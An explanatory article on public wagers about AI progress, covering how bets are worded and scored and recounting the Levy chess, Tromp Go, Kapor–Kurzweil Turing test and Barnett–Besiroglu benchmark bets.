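# Public Bets on AI Progress: How They Are Worded, Settled and Scored

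## What a public bet on AI consists of

A public bet on AI progress is a wager between named people on whether artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or have a stated effect on the world, by a stated date. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, staked $500 each on whether an AI could earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams by January 30, 2029. Barnett picks the AI, Caplan grades it as he would a student, and another economist, Alex Tabarrok, hears any appeal. Barnett handed over his $500 at the start, under terms that Caplan published in *AI Bet!*

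The bet between Barnett and Caplan has every part that a bet needs. The claim is that an AI can do A-grade work in Caplan's courses. The deadline is a day in 2029, the test is six exams with a pass mark, and the judge is Caplan. The odds are even, the stakes are $500 a side, and one party has paid in advance. Barnett is on the faster side, which wins if AI reaches the milestone in time, and Caplan is on the slower side, which wins otherwise.

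The two men disagreed about whether AI deserved the excitement around it. A grade sheet can't settle that, so they had to find a narrower question that it could settle. Forecasters call this step operationalization, which means turning a vague claim into a test with a definite result. It produces the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins.

The terms of a bet can need careful drafting even when official statistics determine the outcome. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a contract agreed on the social network X in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. The side betting on faster growth wins if US real GDP per capita, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. The parties used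 the peak rather than the figure from exactly a year earlier so that a recovery from recession would not count as explosive growth. If GDP per capita falls from 100 to 85 and then returns to 100, it has grown by almost 18% from its low but has only regained its earlier level.

The parties also fixed the data series and agreed to count only human beings in "per capita", even if official statistics later include AI systems. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the statistical agency's third estimate, and later revisions do not change the result. If the agency abandons the series, an arbiter, whom they have yet to choose, decides the outcome. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment of the $300,000 depends on the parties' reputations.

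The criterion doesn't mention AI, so a 15% jump from any other cause would also pay the faster side. That is probably harmless, since few other causes come to mind, but it shows the drawback of a clean test. Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical of AI, deliberately accepted that drawback when he offered a wager that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029. In the passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer prefers unemployment, GDP and wages to "fuzzy terms" such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work), because fuzzy terms let people change the criteria later. Economic figures are hard to dispute, but they are a very indirect measure of what an AI can do. Exam grades are a more direct measure but require someone to do the grading.

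Most bets of the second sort concern language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, one fragment at a time. Companies train it further to follow instructions, after which it can answer exam questions, write software or hold a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4 is one such model, and ChatGPT is a product built on such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Bettors like benchmarks because the outcome is a number that a third party often publishes anyway. The standing worry is contamination, which means that the model's training data included test questions or answers. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan recounts that he first suspected contamination when GPT-4 did well on a midterm he had discussed on his blog, though knowledgeable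 friends assured him that the model had no new training data.

### Bets beside markets, surveys and tournaments

Most people who make public predictions about AI stake nothing on them. A survey collects many such predictions, usually from people with some expertise. In a tournament, many forecasters answer the same questions and are ranked by score. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

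The economist Robin Hanson used a story about Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift other scientists dismissed for decades, to show how a market differs from a single wager. In Hanson (1990), *Could Gambling Save Science*, Wegener opens a market on his theory with a token bet at odds of 1 to 4. His opponents must then either accept what that price implies about his work or bet enough to push it down. Other people can bet on whichever side looks cheap, and Wegener or his children can sell their position long before any jury of geologists meets to judge the theory. In a two-person bet, the odds stay as the two people agreed them, and both normally have to wait for the deadline. In exchange, they can word the bet to fit their own disagreement, and each side has a name attached.

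The same claim can be posed as a wager or as a forecasting question. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) turned Caplan's wagers into 24 forecasting questions with no prize money, on a site where the public submits probabilities.

### Why people bet in public

The idea dates back to at least about 1651, when chemical physicians whom the established doctors had shut out of teaching issued a challenge that Hanson quotes. They proposed to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and similar illnesses, divide them by lot so that each side treated half, and count the funerals, with 300 florins deposited on both sides. Hanson similarly complained that modern academia rewards people for being popular or eloquent, and only loosely for being right. He wanted scholars to risk some credit whenever they claimed it.

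The slogan comes from Tabarrok's 2012 Marginal Revolution post, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. Nate Silver, an election forecaster then at the *New York Times*, had offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, and the newspaper's public editor thought the offer unseemly. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs an insincere speaker more than a sincere one, so willingness to bet is evidence of honest belief. He added that Silver need not favour Obama, because at the odds his own model implied, he should have been willing to let a coin toss decide which side he took.

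Caplan's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012) turns this into a code of conduct. Whoever takes the oath promises, when challenged, to bet on his words, refine them or recant, and to declare any reservations when he makes the bet, "not after I lose it". Refining may matter most, because someone who has to write down what would count as losing often finds, before any money moves, that he meant something weaker. In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan says the purpose of betting is to separate people who state their views clearly from those who stay vague and then claim that events proved them right.

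Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan answered in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under constructive criticism. That answer is a little too simple, because people refuse bets for other reasons too. A writer at Econlib compares the taunt that a refuser must be afraid to the taunts of eight-year-old boys. A reader of the oath, signing as Philo, pointed out that an open offer tends to attract people who know more than the person making it. Another reader doubted that $1,000 from a well-paid academic measures conviction. These objections weaken the case for using bets to test sincerity and for reading much into a refusal. They weaken the case for precision less, since it holds even when the stake is a token.

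### Implied probability

The odds of a bet carry information of their own. Suppose that Ana stakes $60 against Ben's $40 that a song written entirely by an AI will top a named chart by the end of next year. If the chance of this is $p$, Ana gains $40 with probability $p$ and loses $60 with probability $1-p$. She breaks even when $40p = 60(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$. In general, for a bettor who stakes $a$ against an opponent's $b$,

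$$\text{implied probability} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Ana should want the bet if she thinks the chance is above 60%, and Ben should want it if he thinks the chance is below 60%. If Ana believes 80% and Ben believes 40%, each expects, by their own estimate, to come out $20 ahead, which is why such bets happen. Neither of them thinks the chance is exactly 60%. The price shows only that Ana's estimate is higher and Ben's is lower, so Hanson was careful to say that Wegener's 1-to-4 offer would have declared a chance of "at least" 20%.

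The growth bet has the same proportions. The faster side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it needed a 20% chance of winning to break even. The point about evidence is clearer when the stakes are more lopsided. Caplan (2016) lists a 2013 bet in which he would pay $100 if US inflation over any twelve-month window rose above 5% by December 2015, and would otherwise collect $3. His opponent needed a chance of just under 3% to break even. Caplan won, but someone who put the chance at 5% would have had good reason to bet against him, even though they would have expected to lose nineteen times in twenty. Prepayment, inflation and the risk that a loser never pays shift these break-even points somewhat.

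### Calibration and scores

Winning a bet is a coarse measure of judgement. At even odds, a person who thinks a claim is 55% likely and a person who thinks it is 95% likely make the same bet and win the same money. Telling them apart requires their probabilities, preferably for many claims.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained on about 7% of the occasions when the forecast chance was below 20%, but on only half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecaster could evidently tell wetter days from drier ones, but expected far too much rain.

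Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) therefore give forecasters the goal of concentrating their probabilities as much as possible (sharpness) while staying calibrated.

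Two scores combine these qualities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions; lower is better. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice the modern ones.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. In base 2, differences between forecasters come out in bits. Here is how Ana and Ben would score on the question about the song:

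| | Ana says 80% | Ben says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Log score if it happens | −0.32 | −1.32 |
| Log score if it does not | −2.32 | −0.74 |

If the song tops the chart, Ana beats Ben by one bit, because she gave that outcome twice the probability he did. If it does not, Ben wins by about 1.6 bits, because he gave that outcome three times the probability Ana did.

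Both scores are strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the probability she actually believes. For the Brier score this takes one line. If she believes $q$ and says $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and only the first term on the right depends on what she says, so $p = q$ is best. Squaring the gap is what does this. Under a rule that used the plain gap between $p$ and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to announce 100%.

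The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. A person who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a wrong 90%, while the log score doubles from about 3.3 bits to 6.6. Saying 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that when all the forecasters are imperfect, the choice of score can therefore change who comes out ahead. They note that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of questions. This applies with some force to AI, since a forecaster may have a good average only because the questions were easy.

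### The choices that cause disputes

Most disputes over AI bets are about a few details that seem dull when the bet is made. One is which AI system counts. Barnett may choose any AI he likes, but other bettors could require a single publicly available model or rule out web search and other tools. Each of these rules would make it a bet on a different claim.

Another part of a bet is who runs the test, and how. In March 2023 two people separately gave Caplan's exam to GPT-4. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett tried to grade as strictly as Caplan and gave his run 66 out of 100. Caplan gave 73 to answers that a reader had obtained. Both scores are an A on Caplan's scale. Because both the answers and the graders differed, it's unclear how much of the gap came from the grading, but seven points would decide a borderline case. Readers of Caplan's newsletter Bet On It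 also argued over the instructions. One complained that making the model open with "true" or "false" kept it from reasoning its way to an answer. It also matters whether the judge has a stake in the bet. Caplan notes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that the terms make him the judge in his own case, with stand-ins of his own choosing.

The number of attempts allowed can matter more than any of this. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Caplan and Barnett allow one try per exam, but they set no limit on cost. A result that takes a warehouse of computers may not be what the bettor expecting slower progress had in mind.

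A bet also has a deadline, and the exact date can decide who wins. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large member state would leave the European Union before 2020, against someone who thought the union was close to falling apart. Britain voted to leave in 2016, but the negotiations dragged on and it left thirty days after the deadline, so Caplan won. If the talks had ended about a month sooner, he would have lost, even though the union would have been no closer to collapse.

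## Early bets on chess, Go and the Turing test

Bets on board games avoid most of these disputes because the rules of chess and Go already decide who has won. David Levy's 1968 bet on chess had no written terms, and nobody argued about the result. Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil's 2002 bet on whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation required a committee, three judges and 24 hours of interviews for a single trial.

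### Levy's chess match

In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, went to a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence. John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in AI, lost to him at chess and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy replied with a politer version of "put your money where your mouth is". He offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

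The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) gives Levy's account of how the bet grew. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, joined for £250. He wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and insisted on ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who wrote chess programs, added another £250. In about 1974 Michie raised his share by £250, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. That brought the total to £1,250. The bets were all spoken agreements, and Levy would collect if he was still unbeaten at the end of August 1978.

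The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978, against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis. Levy knew that the program looked only a few moves ahead, so he checked each position for short traps and otherwise made moves whose purpose lay beyond its search. He overdid this in the first game and barely drew, then won the next two. With a comfortable lead, he tried a sharp, unsound opening in the fourth game to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to the slow strategy and won the fifth game, which gave him the six-game match by 3½ to 1½.

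A program beat Levy in one game of chess in 1978. If the bettors had meant a single game, his experiment could have lost him the bet. They all understood the bet to be on a match, and McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid. Kozdrowicki never did, so Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

Levy won a further $1,000 from the computer scientist Dan McCracken by staying unbeaten for another five years. By 1984 he could see the programs improving and stopped betting, but he and the magazine *Omni* offered $5,000 to the first team whose program won a match against him. At the end of 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, as he had predicted. This was twenty-one years after his bet with McCarthy, who had expected a program to beat him within ten.

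### Tromp's Go match

The Go bet grew out of a 1997 survey in which Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan, or shodan, the lowest of the expert amateur grades. John Tromp, a Dutch player one grade below that, thought the answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

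Unlike Levy, Tromp named the length of the match at the start, but he and the other bettor still negotiated the terms in 2010. According to the arrangements published on computer-go.info, they agreed on seven games instead of ten. They rejected a time limit of 40 minutes each as too fast, partly because an operator had to relay every move between a real board and the computer, and settled on 90 minutes plus overtime.

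Cook and Tromp took longer to agree on hardware. The 1997 terms allowed any machine that Cook could bring to the playing site. Cook took this to mean what "a serious computer nerd might have at home", so two networked machines would be borderline and twenty would be too many. Tromp was willing to face a cluster and thought a $5,000 limit reasonable. They eventually agreed that Cook had to use a computer in the room for the first two games but could use a remote one for the other five.

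These details mattered because, on some estimates, programs of Tromp's strength already existed. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* gives an estimate of 2 to 3 dan for MoGo, which ran on an 800-node supercomputer in 2008. Zen, probably the strongest program in 2010, had reached 3 dan on an internet Go server the year before. But its author had said it would not play, so Cook, who had bet that some program would beat Tromp, could not use it.

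He used Many Faces of Go on his laptop, and Tromp won 4–0 on December 28 and 29, 2010. According to the International Go Federation's *Flying Finn wins London Open*, Tromp felt the games had been closer than the score. He said he would not repeat the bet, because he expected to lose within a couple of years if programs kept improving at the same rate.

He was right about that. In January 2012 he played Zen in a best-of-five rerun over the internet. He had lost 3–1 by January 17, just over a year after the deadline, according to the results table on computer-go.info. Four years later the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

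### What a match leaves out

Levy and Tromp both won by betting on slower progress, but McCarthy's forecast was eleven years too early and Cook's was only about one, a difference that a tally of wins would not show. A match settles a bet without argument because the rules of the game determine who won, anyone can replay the recorded moves, and nobody has to judge whether the program played well enough.

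A drawback of using a particular person as the yardstick is that their playing strength can change. By 2010, Tromp had been a European 2-dan for years, roughly two grades above his level in 1997, so Cook, who had asked about a 1-dan program, needed one that could beat a 2-dan. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) pointed out that Tromp's win had never formally resolved the original question of when a program would reach shodan (1-dan).

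A person's play also varies from day to day. A forum post by gogameguru, in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, suggested that Tromp may have been tired in 2012, since he was starting games at eight in the evening and played the last one on a Monday. Practice against the program may matter even more. In 1995 two trainee professionals lost to the program HandTalk after giving it a 13-stone head start. Three years later a much weaker amateur gave a commercial version 20 stones and won, having spent many games finding its flaws. Programs of Zen's generation were harder to exploit because their play had a large random element.

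A match result also doesn't show how the program won, which was what McCarthy cared about. In the letter with his cheque, he told Levy that he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program, but the progress had come from programs that examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. If Levy had lost in 1978, McCarthy would have won the bet even though he was wrong about the intelligence of the programs. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post, expresses disappointment for much the same reason. Its writer had hoped that a strong Go program would require an understanding of human thought, but Zen chose moves largely by playing out thousands of semi-random games to see which moves led to wins. Readers objected that Zen also contained a good deal of hand-written Go knowledge, and he added a correction.

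### The Kapor–Kurzweil protocol

The Turing test is meant to measure intelligence more directly than chess or Go. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if people questioning it by text could not reliably tell it from a human. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet that a computer would pass by 2029, and Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would. Their wager was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for long-term predictions. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists the stakes as $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

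Turing had not said how long the questioning should last or how skilled the questioner should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules that he and Kapor agreed to fill those gaps:

1. A committee of three writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses.
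2. Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation calls a session and supplies one computer. Committee members who want a session before the final one in 2029 must find the money for it, and the foundation need not run more than two of these.
3. The committee picks three judges and three human participants, called foils, whom the judges don't know.
4. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours apiece, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 per trial. All four candidates may invent a life story. A session has at least three trials.
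5. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine and then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must label it human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. The ranking is the harder condition, as this invented trial shows:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
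|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even if all three judges took foil C for the machine and the computer for a human, the computer still fails because it outranks only one foil.

The rules don't say how to combine the trials in a session, and this could decide the bet. Suppose a computer imitates people perfectly, so the judges rank the candidates at random and label whoever comes last as the machine. The computer's median rank is 3 or 4 in half of trials, which always passes, and it passes with a median rank of 2 in another sixteenth. Its chance of passing a trial is therefore 9/16, or about 56%. Its chance of winning the session is 18% if it must pass all three trials, 59% if it must pass at least two, and 92% if it must pass at least one. The committee will presumably settle this when it writes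 the detailed procedures, but its members will then know which side each choice favours.

The rules also require judges, foils and committee members to be humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, and they count using an external computer as an enhancement. By 2029 the committee may have to decide whether someone who works with a chatbot every day still qualifies. If the rules prove unfair or impossible to carry out, Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to amend them.

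### Why five-minute chats do not settle it

For years, people have been announcing that a machine has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the claim was about a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) pointed out that the chatbot had passed a different test from the one Kapor and Kurzweil had agreed on. Although Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass, he found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of a conversation with it. He expected many dubious claims before a machine really passed.

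The best evidence since then comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which reports two randomised, pre-registered experiments on separate groups of people. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, about as often as they picked the real person.

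| | Jones and Bergen | Kapor and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 5 minutes, both partners at once | 2 hours with each candidate |
| Humans for comparison | 1 | 3 |
| Who judges | Participants in the experiment | 3 people whom the committee appoints |
| What a judge decides | Which of two partners is human | Human or machine for all four, then a ranking |

If GPT-4.5 could keep up that rate for two hours, it would be doing better than a perfect imitator, and Kapor would probably lose. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could. Participants also chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions, over a live human 23% of the time, which suggests that five minutes of casual chat is an easy test to pass. In two hours a judge can set long tasks, come back to earlier answers and look for contradictions. GPT-4.5 might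 well cope with that too, but Jones and Bergen did not test it, and only a session under the committee's rules can decide the bet.

Headlines seldom make this distinction. In June, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had passed. Kurzweil still seems to regard this as yet to happen. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, from May 2026, reports his prediction that AI will pass the test by 2029, a date he concedes may be conservative.

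Forecasters mostly agreed with Kurzweil when they considered the bet's own rules. In September 2025, the 524 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) put the chance at 85%. That may be too high, because the central estimate on a related Metaculus question, about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, was April 2029. An even chance by April 2029 is hard to reconcile with an 85% chance by the end of that year, unless forecasters thought that Kapor and Kurzweil had set the easier test.

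## Bets settled by benchmark scores

Benchmarks let people bet on language models without organising a match or appointing a panel of judges. The best-documented bet of this kind dates from April 2022, when Matthew Barnett still expected relatively slow AI progress. Someone on the forum LessWrong had written that there was a better than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In reply, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, posted *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by January 1, 2026.

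### The seven milestones

1. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects: a model averages more than 80% in every subject.
2. Training run: a lab trains a single model, other than one for driving, with more than $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. MATH, a set of problems in the style of school competitions: a model averages more than 90% without a calculator or the ability to run code.
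4. APPS, a set of programming problems: a model solves more than 80% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt, passing every test case.
5. Olympiad: an AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on questions that were clearly not in its training data.
6. Dishes: a robot loads an ordinary dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet. It takes less than 120% of the time a person needs and makes errors in fewer than 1% of tests.
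7. Tesla: the company's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The terms also define what counts as evidence. The exam and programming scores have to appear in a public document, and results don't count if the test questions were in the training data. A video of the robot counts only if it comes with a failure rate and timings. Tesla itself has to publish the error rate, including mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

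Tomás B., a LessWrong user, took the even bet, with $500 on each side. The offer also included a second bet on the same milestones, with a deadline of January 1, 2030, and odds of 3 to 1. Nathan Helm-Burger took it, staking $1,500 against $500, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even and believed he had more than that.

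Readers disputed whether the bet tested the claim it was meant to answer. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently turn down an even bet on the milestones, because they may not expect two of them to be met. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who expected such AI soon should give them a much higher chance than 30%. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, thought that software could become dangerous while remaining bad at driving and handling objects, and considered only the MMLU and APPS milestones likely.

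### At least two of seven

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if AI reached at least two milestones. If each milestone has the same probability $p$ and they are all independent, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^7-7p(1-p)^6.$$

The chance that AI reaches at least two of the milestones is 100% minus the chance that it reaches none and the chance that it reaches exactly one. If each milestone has a 10% chance, the result is about 15%. If each has a 25% chance, it is about 56%. An even bet breaks even when each has about a 23% chance, so a person could consider every milestone unlikely and still be wrong to bet on slower progress.

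The milestones were not independent, because better language models would help with the exam, both sets of mathematics problems and the programming problems. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that progress is fast, in which case each milestone has a 40% chance, and an 80% chance that progress is slow, in which case each has a 2.5% chance. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least two rises from 15% to 18%.

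More correlation does not always help the faster side, though. If the milestones were perfectly correlated, AI would reach all of them or none, so the chance of reaching at least two would equal the chance of reaching any given one. That would be 10% in the first case and 25% in the second, compared with 56% in the second case if the milestones were independent.

Correlation matters more once some results are known. Suppose the bettor who gives each milestone a 10% chance sees AI reach one of them early. If the milestones are independent, the chance that AI reaches at least one of the other six is 47%. In the model with fast and slow progress, it is 79%, because the early success makes it much more likely that progress is fast. Someone betting on slower progress who treats one early loss as bad luck is likely to be overconfident about the remaining milestones.

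### Barnett changes his mind

In June 2022, less than three months after the offer, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored just over 50% on MATH. When the benchmark came out, the best score was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 leg and 25% for the 2030 leg.

Barnett concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, not that language models had become surprisingly good at mathematics. He had trusted other people's descriptions of the test as difficult, and only now downloaded the problems and read them. Many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. He also learned that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old, so nobody had really tried to get a high score. One of his opponents argued in the comments that if so much of the ability had been there already, existing models were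 better than Barnett had thought, and he should expect faster progress whatever he now thought of the test. The opponent offered a second bet on something harder than MATH, but Barnett declined because he didn't want to be careless again.

He later went through the whole list in a retrospective, which appears in the comments under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer:

- **MMLU.** Random guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years. Barnett decided that 80% would not even show much competence. A reader thought this too dismissive, since ordinary people had averaged about 35% and experts about 90%.
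- **Training run.** The computing used in the largest runs had been doubling every six months. If that continued, he would easily lose this milestone.
- **MATH.** He estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated intuition.
- **APPS.** DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, had revealed that incorrect programs could pass all the test cases. He had missed this.
- **Olympiad.** He had relied on the researcher Paul Christiano for how hard a gold medal was, and now suspected that Christiano had exaggerated.
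- **Dishes.** This was the only milestone on which he still thought he had been fundamentally right.
- **Tesla.** He had wanted a bar at about human level, but hadn't worked out what that meant in miles. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

Barnett was "quite shocked" by his own reasoning and surprised that so few people had bet against him. Most of the errors he lists are not about AI. He or anyone considering the other side of the bet could have found them in an afternoon by extending the published trends and reading sample questions, which are a better guide to a benchmark's difficulty than its reputation.

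### Conceding early

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the first deadline. Readers were already telling him that he had lost. One said that GPT-4 had met the MMLU condition, but Barnett pointed out that OpenAI had published an average, whereas the terms required more than 80% in every subject. Another suggested that a £900 million supercomputer planned by the British government might meet the $1 billion condition. Barnett answered that the condition referred to the cost of one training run, not the price of a machine.

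He was right on both points and could probably have defended his position for some time, but he was tired of it. He wrote that he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early", and he thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023, and both men paid. One of the winners accepted the money on the understanding that he might return it if AI progress turned out to be slow.

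Early concession means paying before the deadline because losing has become very likely. It avoids arguments about technicalities and is to the loser's credit. But the payment date marks a change in the loser's forecast. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that AI had reached any of the seven milestones. A record of AI bets is therefore better if it lists the concession and the eventual outcome separately.

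Early concessions also tend to come from the side betting on slower progress. AI can reach a milestone years before the deadline, or come so close that this side gives up, but it is harder to be sure that AI will miss a milestone until the deadline is near. A list of bets settled so far is therefore likely to contain too many wins for the side betting on faster progress.

One reader argued that Barnett should accept the claim he had bet against, that dangerous AI was a few years away. Barnett had moved his forecasts, but unevenly. His median date for an AI that would score very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. His median date for an AI that would radically transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and was still that late because he expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay the effects. Losing the bet did not settle the argument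 because the bet had mostly been about AI that could do well on exams.

Most traders agreed with Barnett that he would probably lose. In February 2025 Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money prediction market, gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 part of the bet. A related market gave them a 2% chance of winning the 2030 part.

### Where the milestones stood at the deadline

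The concession turned out to be justified, because by the summer of 2025 AI had reached two of the milestones on any ordinary reading of the terms, enough for the side betting on faster progress to win both legs.

| Milestone | Position on January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| MATH | Reached |
| Olympiad | Reached |
| MMLU | Average far above 80%, but probably not every subject |
| Training run | Arguable on cost, nowhere near on operations |
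| APPS | Unclear |
| Dishes | Not reached |
| Tesla | Not reached |

In May 2024 Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 gave a score of 91.1% on MATH for a specialised version of the model, without tools. The model produced 256 answers to each problem and a selection procedure picked one. With a single answer per problem, it scored 80.6%. The bet required a first-attempt score for APPS but not for MATH, so 91.1% arguably counted. That September OpenAI reported 94.8% for its model o1 with single answers, so it no longer mattered whether the Gemini score counted. AI systems reached the olympiad milestone in July 2025, with gold-medal scores on that year's problems.

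The MMLU condition may have been impossible to meet. Barnett and Besiroglu required 80% in every subject to make sure the model had no weak spots, so the outcome depended on the worst-written part of the exam. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled. A model that knew virology perfectly could score below 80% if enough of the answer key was wrong.

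The training-run milestone had two thresholds, $1 billion and $10^{30}$ operations, which turned out to be very far apart. At $3 an hour, $1 billion rents an advanced AI chip for about 333 million hours. If the chip sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, it performs about $5\times10^{26}$ operations in that time, or one two-thousandth of $10^{30}$. Public estimates for the largest runs of 2025 were around the lower of these operation counts, so the result would have depended on which cloud price the parties used. Labs had largely moved on from APPS to other programming tests. Barnett had foreseen this, writing on Manifold that he would probably lose unless people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet.

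The two physical milestones had not been met. Companies had filmed robots loading dishwashers, but the terms required a full cycle at nearly human speed, with a published failure rate. Tesla published collision rates only for cars with a supervising driver, and these leave out the mistakes the driver prevented. Another company might have done better than Tesla. A reader had asked in 2022 why the milestone named Tesla when the big advance could come from Waymo, and by the deadline Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities. A milestone open to any company would have better suited a bettor interested in self-driving.

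The physical tasks remained unsolved the longest, though in his retrospective Barnett had stood by only the dishwashing task. The two clear successes were both in mathematics. If "two of seven" was meant to show broad progress, the bet should have required the two to come from different groups, such as one written test and one physical task. Under that rule, Barnett and Besiroglu would have had a good chance of winning the 2026 leg.

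### Faulty questions

Researchers could find the errors in MMLU because its questions are public. Errors are harder for outsiders to find in a benchmark such as FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, which were kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers.

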